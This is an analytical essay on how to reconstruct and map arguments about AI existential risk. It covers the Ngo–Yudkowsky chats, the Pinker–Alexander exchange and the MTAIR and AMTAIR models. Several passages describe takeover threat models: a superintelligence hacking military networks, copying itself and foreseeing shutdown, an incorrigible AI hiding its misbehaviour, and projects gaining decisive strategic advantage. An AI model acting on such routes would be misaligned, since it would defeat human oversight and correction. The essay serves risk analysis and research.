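People who think the fear of extinction by AI is overblown have mostly made their case in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt three of the most popular arguments as premises and conclusions. The distraction argument is the one Mitchell made in the Munk Debate, that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. According to the argument from human frailty, AI threatens our existence only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so work on those failings leaves little need for separate work on AI takeovers. According to the checkpoints argument, people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. Its premises run roughly as follows:

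- A superintelligent AI could come to threaten humanity only by passing several distinct checkpoints.
- The checkpoints include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, developing a fully automated economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
- At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
- Conclusion. People can prevent a superintelligent AI from destroying them by making the right decisions at these points.

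Swoboda and colleagues assembled this list from several critics. The checkpoint about building comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote of an all-powerful, malevolent computer, "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." The off switch comes from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. The middle of the list comes from an essay by Blake Richards and three co-authors. Swoboda and colleagues wanted a plausible reconstruction of a line of thought that runs through the sources. They say they are not much concerned with exegetic accuracy, that they attribute no premise to any particular person, and that they did not try to find out whether any author endorses a whole argument.

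A reader who forgets that warning and takes the whole argument to be Pinker's would believe that Swoboda and colleagues had refuted him on hacking and backups, about which he makes no claim in that sentence. Swoboda and colleagues think that four of the five checkpoints come too late, because a superintelligence could make its own money, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anybody tried to switch it off. They find the remaining checkpoint, the decision not to build a superintelligence, more promising, but they doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in time or agree to stop. (No leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.) Only this last part of their argument addresses Pinker's sentence.

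The conclusion is also oddly weak. It is only that people *can* prevent the catastrophe, and those who fear extinction tend to agree. Swoboda and colleagues quote an article in which Bengio and others write that there is a responsible path if we have the wisdom to take it. If the critics mean that people probably will intervene, the reconstruction understates their view. If they mean only that people could, they don't disagree with Bengio on this point. An email to Pinker or Richards might have settled which they meant.

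Swoboda and colleagues used counterexamples to choose between readings. The argument from human frailty needs the premise that AI can pose an existential risk only where there is human frailty. Read narrowly, this looks false, since researchers working separately, none of them doing anything foolish, might produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is a frailty too. Swoboda and colleagues reject that reply because on such a broad reading any harm from any technology would count as frailty, which makes the premise true but uninformative. This is a reasonable way to treat an absent opponent, but it doesn't show whether any of the people they quote meant the narrow reading, the broad one or something between.

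The distraction argument suffers more from the absence of the people who make it. In the reconstruction, talk of extinction distracts in four ways: it feeds hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies frame the public debate around the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anybody. Money for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains that more simply. This answers critics who believe in the four effects. But Mitchell mentions none of them in the remark they quote, and her complaint could rest on the scarcity of attention alone. The part of their case that bears on her claim is separate evidence that interest in AI ethics, judged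 by internet searches and funding, has held steady or grown.

### One sentence in three drafts

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both AI safety researchers, went to the other extreme. Yudkowsky thinks that making advanced AI safe, or *aligned*, is so hard that we will probably fail. Ngo is more hopeful, partly because AI might do much of the alignment work before it becomes dangerous. They argued by text chat in September 2021, with Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares moderating. After each of the first two sessions, Ngo summarized both sides in a shared document, and Yudkowsky commented on the wording. They later published the chats with the summaries and comments, so readers can compare Ngo's restatements with Yudkowsky's responses.

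Ngo's first summary described Yudkowsky's view of what has to happen once somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as versatile as a person. The builders must align it to some extent, avoid scaling it up past the point where their methods fail, and use it for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a lethal version. Ngo then attributed to Yudkowsky the view that "our alignment techniques will not be good enough" for this.

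Yudkowsky objected the same day. He wrote that the techniques were not *on course* to be good enough, and that saying they will not be amounts to lying down and dying. Ngo changed the phrase to "will be very far from adequate". This described a larger shortfall, as Yudkowsky had also asked, but kept the word "will". Yudkowsky objected again the next day, explaining that he was not making an unconditional prediction of failure. Ngo asked whether adding "on our current trajectory" would fix it, and Yudkowsky said yes.

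Ngo's first two drafts predict that alignment will fail, whereas Yudkowsky was claiming that it will fail if people go on roughly as they are. Someone could try to refute those drafts by describing a change of course that might work, and Yudkowsky could agree without giving up his claim. The conditional claim also gives people a reason to act rather than give up. But the first draft was not far from his forecast, since he also wrote that we are more than an order of magnitude away from surviving "unless a miracle occurs".

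Most of Yudkowsky's other corrections to claims about AI follow the same pattern. Where Ngo wrote that a powerful AI's search for solutions "is so general", Yudkowsky wanted "is by default". He changed "It'll be very hard to" constrain that search to "I don't currently see how to". When Ngo attributed to him the view that no training regime would keep an AI focused on its task rather than on manipulating people, Yudkowsky said he meant the regimes people will come up with first, in the short time before somebody else destroys the world. Ngo was careful and tried hard to be fair, but he kept turning claims about defaults into claims about necessity. Soares suggested that Ngo write out the general point for himself. The point is that Yudkowsky doesn't think it's impossible to build an AI with almost any given safety property, but he thinks such properties don't arise by default and that learning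 to produce them takes a worrying amount of time.

Other corrections were about emphasis. Ngo called consequentialism, here meaning choosing actions for their predicted results, "the core concept" that people have trouble grasping. Yudkowsky wanted it to be "a concept, which some people have had trouble grasping". He explained that he talks about whatever his current listener finds hard to accept, so the time he spends on an idea reflects the listener's doubts more than what he considers central. Before publication he also asked people not to summarise the dialogue by stating his main idea or key point. He wanted them to write "Eliezer replied that", so that they would report what they had observed rather than guess at his state of mind.

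Ngo defended his choices. He said he had stressed one thought experiment, about a machine that selects the future in which some outcome happens, because Yudkowsky had said that a similar story about time travel had made the idea of optimisation click for him. He had stressed consequentialism because it kept coming up. Both reasons are good, and a third person with only the transcript would probably have made the same choices.

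Even quoting Yudkowsky's own words could misrepresent him. Ngo's second summary included two sentences in which Yudkowsky asked himself whether he could explain how he knew something and said he was not sure he could. The summary left out the long attempt to explain that followed in the chat. Yudkowsky pointed out that this gave a false picture of how willing he was to try, and Ngo deleted the two sentences.

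Yudkowsky accepted some restatements outright. Soares had compared a plan that really works to a laser, whose parts all point the same way and refocus when something gets in its path. People who try to shut an AI down are another obstacle in that path, so it is hard to build a plan that corrects for every obstacle except them. Yudkowsky wrote "GOOD ANALOGY" under that passage, which contains no quotation from him, so a restatement can pass the test without quoting the speaker.

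The checking in these September sessions went mostly one way. Yudkowsky had restatements of his position to correct, but when Ngo asked him to summarise Ngo's position, Yudkowsky replied that he was not sure he could do so "in a non-straw way", which left Ngo with nothing to correct. In one study of the AI risk dispute, however, two opposed groups could summarise each other's arguments.

### What Ngo still got wrong

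After two rounds of corrections, Ngo still misread part of Yudkowsky's position. At the end of the month he wrote up his own views, and Yudkowsky commented on them in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (Ngo, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2021). Ngo predicts there that AI will become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while it is still far from fully general, and he adds that Yudkowsky seems not to expect this. "Eh?" Yudkowsky wrote. "I'm pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends." He did not expect a comparably narrow AI to design molecular machines, which he considers a different order of problem.

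The transcript would have been enough to check this restatement. On 5 September Yudkowsky had told Ngo that a shallow system might prove a famous conjecture by combining an enormous number of memorised patterns, and that Yudkowsky's own model of intelligence did not rule this out. Ngo had grouped theorem-proving with a range of other tasks on which the two may well disagree. If he had separated them, his claim about Yudkowsky would have been narrower and more likely to be right.

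The researcher Rohin Shah, who had no access to the speakers, also summarized the conversation. His summary in the Alignment Newsletter (2022) consists of a four-step argument from Yudkowsky, five points from Ngo, and Yudkowsky's responses. Shah's version of the responses includes the qualifications Yudkowsky had insisted on, that constrained AIs are certainly possible and that "on our current trajectory" the first AGI will probably not be one. But in one of the four steps, Shah writes that training will eventually produce general consequentialist reasoning because that is the only way to keep getting more impressive results. Yudkowsky had corrected Ngo on almost exactly this point, remarking that very little is universally necessary across all possible mind designs. So he would probably accept most of Shah's summary but ask for a change to that clause.

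The same issue covers another dialogue, between Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano, about whether AI progress will come in sudden jumps. Shah thought they were mostly talking past each other, and gave up on summarising their replies. He listed the ideas behind each view separately and found that he believed all of them to some degree. He was not sure that either man would strongly disagree with anything on the lists, though he presumed that they disagreed strongly about other claims not yet made explicit. To get any further, one would have to show both lists to Yudkowsky and Christiano.

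### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate about AI. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 with one ending in which a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), and Pinker continued the argument on 23 November in a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026).

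Each man restated the other's position in public without first showing him a draft. If the other man judged the restatement, he did so in his next article or post. The table compares three positions that each man attributed to the other with what the other has written. "Stronger" means that the man holds a related but weaker position than the one his opponent attributed to him.

| Supposed holder | Position as the opponent put it | What the supposed holder wrote | Mark |
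|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker | In-person debates are confrontational and do not seek truth | Pinker: formal debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" | Accurate |
| Pinker | People who fear AI are "paranoid and preposterous" | Pinker: most of the doom *scenarios* are preposterous; he never called Alexander paranoid | Stronger than what he holds |
| Pinker | At each new GPT, further gains in intelligence were implausible | Pinker in 2023: "I doubt it will improve exponentially" | Stronger than what he holds |
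| Alexander | Intelligence is a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through people to AI | Alexander: a general factor of cognition exists across animal species, and something like it across AI models | Accurate |
| Alexander | Superintelligence consists of "perfect omniscience" | Alexander: AI will at some point exceed human intelligence, and progress will level off eventually | Not held |
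| Alexander | He forecasts an AI doomsday, with 2027 as the likeliest year | *AI 2027* puts the killing in mid-2030; Alexander's odds of extinction are between one in five and one in three | Stronger than what he holds |

Pinker's sentence about intelligence supplied two rows because half of it describes Alexander's view correctly. Pinker wrote that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated upwards until it becomes omniscience. He was describing the scenarios in general, but in a letter to Alexander, who took the description as addressed to him. Alexander does defend treating intelligence as a quantity, citing studies of rats, primates and birds, and the fact that AI models that are better at translating also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. But he does not rely on omniscience. He says his argument requires only that each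 generation of AI be more intelligent than the last and that one eventually surpass us.

Pinker also claims in his letter that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge it can get only through observation and experiment. Alexander can accept this too, since an AI could surpass people at everything and still have to run experiments. They more likely disagree about whether an AI that has to learn by experiment could still overpower humanity. The ending of *AI 2027* presupposes that it could. Pinker presumably thinks it couldn't, given what he calls most such scenarios, but he may be relying mainly on people's ability to avoid building such an AI.

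The 2023 remark is weak support for Alexander's restatement, because someone who doubts that AI will improve exponentially may still expect it to improve. Alexander has better evidence from 2022, when he and Pinker argued over whether larger models would get past errors such as failing to add one trophy to two. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that they would not. Larger models did get past those errors, and Alexander mentions that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If Pinker guessed as reported, he was wrong, but a wrong guess about one kind of error does not mean he believed AI had stopped getting more intelligent. He would also be unlikely to put it that way, since he objects to ranking minds on a single scale. Alexander had restated Pinker's view in terms Pinker rejects, much as von Wendt did with Mitchell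 and orthogonality.

Pinker's treatment of the forecast is milder than the table suggests, because he supplies the qualifications himself. He calls the exterminating version the "race" ending, gives Alexander's odds, and notes that Alexander has given no dates and that the authors' median dates were later than 2027. Still, he introduces the passage with "This is the way the world ends" and then remarks that 2027 is about six weeks away. The quoted passage puts the extermination in mid-2030, so 2027 must belong to an earlier step. And someone who puts the odds of extinction at no more than one in three thinks it probably won't happen.

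Pinker's own account doesn't settle the dispute over "paranoid and preposterous." He answers that he has never called Alexander names, and that attacking an idea differs from attacking a person. But Alexander's complaint was that Pinker had said "or boost[ed] other people saying" that worriers in general are paranoid, or are scared only because they are male. Both statements could be true. Pinker is an authority on what he believes about people who fear AI, but checking what he has shared on social media would require reading the posts.

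Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, puts Alexander and Pinker closer together than either of them does. In this reading, both consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban. They disagree only about what kind of thing it is, and on that point Robbins asks Alexander, "Smarter at what?" The reading is a usable hypothesis, but we don't know whether either man accepts it. An analyst would want to ask them before reporting that they agree about policy, because "regulated" can cover anything from a labelling rule to a licence for every large model.

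### When a speaker disowns a fair restatement

Speakers have the last word on what they believe but not on what their published argument shows or requires, and a denial can shift from one to the other. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo argues that humans outdid chimpanzees mainly because culture and a range of small adaptations directed their intelligence towards useful skills, without much change in how their brains work. He contrasts this with Yudkowsky's "non-microfoundational extrapolation", meaning that Yudkowsky projects from the gap between chimpanzees and humans without explaining the mechanism behind it. Yudkowsky flatly denied this, saying that he never sounds confident unless he thinks he has a more detailed picture of the mechanisms than the other person is using. He keeps the details to himself because a convincing and correct list of what current systems lack would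 help people build AGI. Ngo replied, "apologies for the incorrect inference".

Ngo had, however, made two claims. The first was about how Yudkowsky reasons, and Yudkowsky's denial settles it unless one thinks he is mistaken about himself. The second was about what Yudkowsky had written, where the closest thing to an explanation Ngo had found was some brainstorming at the end of a post. The denial doesn't change this, since a reader who has only the published argument still sees an extrapolation without a mechanism and can't inspect the mechanism Yudkowsky says he has. An analyst in this position should record both the belief as the speaker reports it and the argument as published.

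The same goes for Alexander's statement that his argument requires only that AI surpass us. He can say that he doesn't believe in omniscience. But whether getting from "more intelligent than people" to "able to kill everyone" requires a stronger premise is a question of logic, on which his opinion counts for no more than a competent critic's. In their reply to the checkpoints argument, Swoboda and colleagues rely on a superintelligence that finds unknown flaws in critical software, sways public opinion and foresees attempts to switch it off. These abilities go well beyond outperforming people on average, though they fall far short of omniscience. If Alexander's conclusion needs something similar, the analyst should add it to the reconstruction as an implicit premise, even if he wouldn't have thought to mention it.

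Speakers also have reasons to be fussy or evasive about restatements. Any restatement sounds blunter than the original, and a person who has just seen a good objection to the blunt version is tempted to deny ever having held it. Soares thought that Yudkowsky was sometimes too strict with Ngo. If a safety property doesn't come for free and we are not on course to have time to produce it, Soares wrote, then shortening this to "you can't" is "quite reasonable when summarizing", though the distinction matters a great deal to anyone who accepts the surrounding arguments. Both remarks seem right, and which one applies depends on the use of the summary. "You can't" would do in a newspaper, but it would misstate the proposition on which Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree.

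Approval can mislead as well. Ana would probably like the reconstruction that gave her a better premise than the one she had in mind, and she might adopt that premise on the spot. The analyst could then truthfully report that she holds the premise, but not that she held it during the debate.

People also change their minds, so a record of whether someone accepts a restatement needs a date. Schmidt's line about turning the computers off comes from 2016. By 2023 he was saying that AI poses an existential risk, though because of malicious users rather than a superintelligence, and Swoboda and colleagues record the change in a footnote. If they had asked him in 2025 whether being able to turn the computers off settled the matter, he might have rejected an argument he had made in 2016. Ngo volunteers that he was closer to Yudkowsky's view of pattern-memorising systems before the GPT models appeared.

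In late September 2021, Yudkowsky told Ngo that banning dangerous AI would require credible threats of military action against America's former allies. Carl Shulman pointed out that the most advanced chips all come from a single supply chain, which makes them much easier to control than most technologies. On 4 October, Yudkowsky wrote that this had changed his view somewhat. He now thought that controlling AI chips might be possible with less drastic cooperation than he had supposed, though he worried that the control would not last if other countries began to copy the supply chain. If he had approved a summary of his position in September, it would have needed another round of comments nine days later.

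## Maps of the AI risk argument drawn from the literature

An analyst can also start from a map of the whole dispute. To make one, somebody reads the literature, lists the questions its authors disagree on, and draws how the answer to each one affects the others. The analyst should then be able to place a remark from a debate on the map and see what else it affects. Rohin Shah, who later summarised the Yudkowsky dialogues, drew a map of this kind with Ben Cottier in August 2019.

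### The 2019 diagram

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, by Cottier and Shah, diagrams hypotheses that they considered both important and controversial. They hoped the diagram would help researchers identify their disagreements. Many of the boxes hold a yes-or-no question, such as whether the best model of the first AGI is a single agent that pursues its goals without limit. People who say yes have reason to expect a superintelligence that resists correction, and so to want something close to a proof of safety, but those who say no, perhaps because they expect a large collection of specialised AI services, can hope to fix problems as they appear.

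Some arrows are labeled "Defer", for people who think a question is too unclear to answer yet. Von Wendt's table of the Munk Debate could have used that option for Mitchell, since nobody had asked her about orthogonality.

The answer to one box can also limit the answers to others. Some researchers hope to learn by trial and error how to build a corrigible AI, one that helps its overseers and accepts correction from them. Cottier and Shah point out that this plan assumes there will be plenty of chances to try, so anyone who holds it must also reject a sudden jump in AI's abilities. So when a speaker defends trial and error, an analyst can list "no sudden jump" as a likely implicit premise.

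The arrows stand for flows of evidence and other loose relations, and Cottier and Shah warn readers not to follow them blindly. When a reader asked why an arrow ran from agent-like AI to people losing out economically, the reply was that months had passed and the original reason was no longer certain. According to the same reply, another arrow was missing because of the diagram's "clutter budget", so a missing arrow does not mean that Cottier and Shah thought two questions were unrelated.

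The diagram's omissions matter more for public debates, because a map of the disagreements within one community can leave out the main arguments of that community's critics. The diagram omits premises that seemed uncontroversial within the AI safety community, including orthogonality, which Müller and Cannon's whole objection is about. A reader also noticed that it has no place for deliberate misuse of AI, or for the question of whether AI researchers will be careful by default. Mitchell thought a malicious user was the only plausible route to catastrophe, and LeCun relied on the good sense of the people building AI.

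### The MTAIR project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to extend the diagram and turn it into a model that computes probabilities. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, Cottier contributed, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the first year. The team presented a preliminary version in a 2021 series of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, partly to collect criticism from other researchers, which it regarded as a form of expert elicitation. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022.

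Different team members wrote different parts, drawing on a literature review and their own understanding, and outside researchers, including Shah, commented on drafts. This is a reasonable way to find out which positions exist, but it doesn't measure how many people hold each one, and it leaves the wording of every question to the team.

The map consists of modules, each containing its own nodes (boxes). One module collects analogies and prior beliefs about intelligence, drawn from human evolution, the brain, cultural history and the history of AI. Others cover the paths to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks), the speed of progress around and after that point, and the chance that training produces a system with goals of its own. Further modules cover the effect of safety research and the ways things could go wrong.

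The module on analogies separates whether a claim is true from how much it matters, two questions that debaters often confuse. For example, some people argue that the human neocortex has a uniform design, which suggests that a simple algorithm underlies intelligence and that improving AI near the human level will be easy. The software weighs this evidence with a naive Bayes classifier, a standard method that treats each piece of evidence as independent of the rest. Suppose a reader starts at even odds between "easy" and "hard" and thinks a uniform neocortex is twice as likely if improvement is easy as if it is hard. On learning that the neocortex is uniform, the reader moves to odds of two to one, or 67 percent, for "easy". Another reader who accepts the same fact but thinks it equally likely in both cases stays at 50 percent. These readers disagree only about the fact's relevance, which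 an argument map would show with an undercut.

The independence assumption is a weakness here. The small size of the human genome and the uniformity of the neocortex are both reasons to think that brain design is simple, so treating them as independent may count much of the same evidence twice.

Misreadings can enter this kind of map as easily as they enter a debate. The team cited Yudkowsky's remark about GPT-3, a language model that had written a working app, as evidence that improving AI is easy. A reader thought Yudkowsky meant instead that a simple program can learn many skills and need not be a collection of specialised modules. A team member agreed and explained that the team had drawn an inference from Yudkowsky's claim, so the position on the map was partly the team's own.

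### From a crux to a catastrophe, node by node

The other modules lead to the module on failures. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* describes this module, which starts with the question of whether HLMI arises at all. If it does, the next question is whether it will be corrigible. That depends on the success of several lines of safety research, and on whether training has produced a system that pursues goals of its own.

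If HLMI is corrigible, people can deal with dangerous behaviour as it arises, and the node "Correct course as we go" is probably true. If HLMI is incorrigible, the outcome depends on whether the AI hides its misbehaviour, which makes people less likely to notice it, and on how fast progress is, since fast progress makes them less likely to stop it in time. Another way out, which does not require corrigibility, is for AI systems close to HLMI to advance safety research faster than they advance AI's abilities.

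A separate node, "HLMI aligned ahead of time", covers research that aims to get the AI's values right on the first attempt. Speed matters less for this research, because it doesn't rely on catching mistakes afterwards. The node "Misaligned HLMI" is true only if HLMI arises, people cannot correct course, and nobody has aligned it in advance.

Misalignment alone does not amount to a catastrophe, so the module next considers whether some project gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to neutralise any opposition. A project might be a company team, an army or a rogue group, together with its AI. Governments, laws and rival AI systems may prevent any project from gaining this advantage. Otherwise, a single project may pull ahead before competitors exist or defeat them later, or several AI systems may gain the advantage as a coalition.

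One submodule estimates how a project could win through economic growth, without attacking or manipulating anyone. The team assumes that a project producing more than half of the world's output has in effect taken over. As an invented example, suppose a project starts at 1 percent of world output and the rest of the economy stands still. To reach half of world output, it has to grow from 1 unit to 99, which takes between six and seven doublings. If it doubles every year and has a one-year lead, its rivals will catch up long before it finishes. If it doubles every month, it finishes in about seven months and the lead is enough. Two people who disagree about growth after HLMI will therefore disagree about whether this route would work, even if they agree on everything else.

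The team treats this route as giving a minimum for the chance of takeover, since history suggests that a project could take over with less than half of the economy. Hitler took control of Germany largely by political manipulation, and Napoleon built much of his army while conquering Europe. The team admits that these analogies may fail, and is very uncertain about how large an advantage is enough.

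Another group of nodes concerns whether the AI would seek influence if it had the opportunity. This depends partly on instrumental convergence, the thesis that capable agents with almost any goal will want to acquire resources and preserve themselves. It also depends on whether HLMI will be the kind of agent the thesis describes. Cottier and Shah had singled out nearly the same question as a strong crux, and the team had not finished the module for it when they published.

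The answer on decisive advantage then separates two families of outcomes. If the leading project gains the advantage and is misaligned, the result is the node "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI". A project can also count as misaligned because the people who run it have terrible aims, which gives misuse the place it lacked in 2019. If nobody gains the advantage, the module turns to loss of control, which can happen in several ways:

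- In a slow-rolling catastrophe, many AI systems pursue imperfect substitutes for what people want, and civilisation drifts irreversibly off course.
- In a correlated automation failure, many misaligned systems seek influence and together take power from people.
- In the outcome the team calls "Extreme Moloch", AI does what its users want, but competition between the users destroys most of what they value.

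The drift and the collective seizure of power both require misaligned AI, and probably a society too dependent on AI to switch it off. Ruinous competition requires neither. The team says this part is too binary because it does not allow for a world with some aligned and some misaligned systems, or for one that loses control temporarily and then recovers.

### Probabilities, and what the team finished

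The team built the map in Analytica, a program for drawing models whose boxes can hold numbers and formulas. They planned to ask experts for the probabilities and let users replace them with their own. The software would then run many random trials and calculate how often each outcome occurred.

An invented example shows how this could locate a disagreement. Suppose that people fail to correct course 70 percent of the time with an incorrigible AI and 10 percent of the time with a corrigible one. A pessimist thinks HLMI is 80 percent likely to be incorrigible, and an optimist thinks it is 10 percent likely. The pessimist should then expect correction to fail 58 percent of the time, and the optimist 16 percent. If both put 90 percent on each of the other two conditions, given the rest, the probability of misaligned HLMI is 47 percent for the pessimist and 13 percent for the optimist. Corrigibility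 is a double crux on these numbers, because the optimist's probability would rise to 57 percent if he became certain that the AI will be incorrigible, and the pessimist's would fall to 8 percent if she became certain that it will be corrigible.

The team completed a qualitative version of most of the map's modules and, according to its 2022 report, an initial software implementation that can accept probability estimates. The links between safety research and the rest of the map were still approximate. Englander wrote in a forum comment that the team had not yet done much of the quantitative work or the formal elicitation. No full set of expert probabilities for the map seems to have appeared since.

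The project continued on a smaller scale in 2023, when *A model based approach to AI existential risk* presented a working Analytica model of a single argument, Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise case that power-seeking AI threatens humanity. One of the model's builders then discussed it in a workshop with research fellows, who found the premises ambiguous. They took "alignment is hard" to mean that at least one advanced system would be misaligned, and that any given system had a reasonable chance of it. But somebody could accept this and still expect well-aligned systems to defend people against the misaligned one. Several fellows wanted to split the premise in two. They also found "advanced capabilities" too vague and warned against using a forecast for "AGI" to answer a question about "transformative AI", because the definitions differ.

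The article offers a precedent for using models to settle arguments. For decades, 22 organisations disagreed about what to do with old oil platforms off the Californian coast, and after someone introduced a model, 20 of them agreed on a plan. This is encouraging, but the organisations were choosing between options for structures that already existed. The article also reports that experts on AI risk commonly give figures as far apart as 15 and 80 percent for the same question, and the workshop suggests that some of them may be answering different questions.

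### Automating the map

Building such models by hand takes a lot of expert time. In the master's thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to automate this work with language models. The system, AMTAIR, turns a text into a structured outline of its claims and then into a Bayesian network.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Every variable has a table giving its probability for each combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of the matching entries:

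P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The usual illustration of a Bayesian network has rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. *AMTAIR*, the thesis's chapter on the system, gives rain a probability of 0.2. The sprinkler runs with probability 0.01 if it rains and 0.4 if it does not. The grass is wet with probability 0.99 with both rain and the sprinkler, 0.8 with rain alone, 0.9 with the sprinkler alone and 0.01 with neither. These numbers give a 45 percent chance of wet grass. The network also supports reasoning from effect to cause, so somebody who sees wet grass should raise the probability of rain from 20 to 35 percent. MTAIR's software cannot reason backwards along an arrow like this, though it lets modellers join nodes with formulas of any kind.

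Filling in the probability tables takes the most work. A yes-or-no claim with three yes-or-no parents needs probabilities for eight combinations, and one with ten parents needs 1,024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, still lists this effort among the limits of such networks, along with the computation they require. It lists their explicit causal structure and their ability to be updated with new evidence as strengths.

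AMTAIR works in two stages. First, a language model lists the text's claims in a version of the Argdown notation, with causes indented beneath their effects. A person can check this outline before any probabilities are added. The program then turns the outline into a list of questions, one for every probability the network needs. In the second stage, a language model answers the questions from the text, in an extended notation called BayesDown, and ordinary code builds the network.

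In the rain example, the source text is three sentences long and contains no numbers, so the program has to supply them. It turned the statement that people "usually don't" run the sprinkler when it rains into a probability of 0.01, which is closer to "almost never". When a text gives no information about a probability, AMTAIR uses the least informative assumption, which is 50 percent for a yes-or-no question considered on its own. An analyst who sees 0.5 in the finished network needs to know whether the author was undecided or said nothing about the question.

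The thesis also seems to have swapped two results for this example. It gives an overall probability of 0.322 for wet grass and 0.448 for the sprinkler, but by its own tables 0.322 belongs to the sprinkler and 0.448 is close to the figure for the grass. The mistake does not affect the network, which needs only the tables. But the thesis reports that the probabilities passed its coherence check, which apparently covered whether they summed to one and whether the tables were complete.

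AMTAIR also changes what the notation means. In ordinary Argdown, a plus sign marks a claim that supports another, but AMTAIR's instructions to the language model use it to mark a cause. The two relations can run in opposite directions, since smoke supports the claim that there is a fire, but the fire causes the smoke. Ben's remark that nobody has lost control of a chess program is evidence about future AI but doesn't cause anything in the future, so it has no natural place in AMTAIR's outline. Undercuts have no natural place there either, because the outline links causes to effects and has no way to attack a link.

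### How accurate the extraction is

Meyer applied the system to Carlsmith's argument, producing a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows, and reports that it captured the main causal chain. For a comparison with people, Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer separately extracted the structure and probabilities of a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how present-day AI might contribute to existential risk. Each took four to six hours. According to the thesis's appendix *The Validation Frontier*, they agreed on about 85 percent of the main causal relationships and 70 percent of the nodes, after allowing for different names. Their probability estimates correlated at about 0.6. Their estimates of the chance of nuclear conflict if AI compromises political decisions differed by as much as 30 percentage points.

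The same appendix gives AMTAIR a structural F1 score of 0.75 to 0.80 on well-structured arguments. F1 combines the share of correct items a program finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The program's probabilities fell within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70 percent of cases. It performed about 20 percent worse on informal blog posts than on academic papers.

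These figures deserve little weight. The appendix does not say how many texts or claims they are based on. The chapter on the system describes comprehensive validation as future work and discusses what an assessment "would likely reveal". It also says that AMTAIR processed the Bucknall paper in under two minutes, but *Bucknall Case Study*, the appendix on that paper, describes how the system would probably handle it. That appendix prints two nearly identical copies of one human extraction, so readers cannot recompute the two people's agreement.

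The finding that people agree more on structure than on probabilities is more believable, because words like "may" don't specify a probability. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen write that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", and Meyer thinks reasonable readers could take this to mean anything from 40 to 70 percent. If an analyst converts two speakers' words into numbers and finds them 30 points apart, the gap may come from the analyst's interpretation. Newer language models than the GPT-4 and Claude versions Meyer used would probably extract more accurately, but they cannot recover a number that the author never had in mind.

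Coders can also reasonably disagree about an argument's structure. *The Validation Frontier* gives two reasonable outlines of the same short passage, which says that advanced AI will probably seek resources and protect itself, and that without careful alignment this could be catastrophic. One outline is a simple chain from advanced AI through unaligned goals to catastrophe. The other has separate nodes for seeking resources, self-protection and the failure of alignment. If an opponent replies, "We'll solve alignment," the reply attacks a specific node in the second outline. In the first, it has to attack a node that combines alignment with several other things, and a strict coder might say that it misses the argument.

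### Placing a debate on the map

MTAIR's fixed list of questions is its most useful feature for an analyst with a transcript. The list was written before the debate, so it was not tailored to make either speaker look evasive. Readers of the Munk Debate did not share a list of questions. The table below places some positions that LeCun and Mitchell took on stage or in their interviews on MTAIR's map.

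| Position | Place on the map | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell: superhuman AI is a long way off | Whether HLMI arises | If it never arises, there is no misaligned HLMI |
| LeCun: people will make AI docile | Whether HLMI is corrigible | People can probably correct course |
| LeCun: there will be no sudden jump | Speed of progress | People have more time to catch mistakes |
| LeCun: the good side will have better AI | Whether rivals and institutions prevent a decisive advantage | Takeover by one project is less likely |
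| Mitchell: society's institutions stand in an attacker's way | The same node | The same |
| Mitchell: talk of extinction distracts from present harms | None | Nothing on the map |

Placed like this, LeCun's point about better AI covers only part of the danger. It is a reason to doubt that any single project will take over, but the outcomes under loss of control arise when no project has done so. A speaker worried about slow drift could accept everything LeCun says here. LeCun may still have answered Bengio and Tegmark. If they were arguing that one AI would seize power, his reply addressed their argument, but only the transcript can show whether they were.

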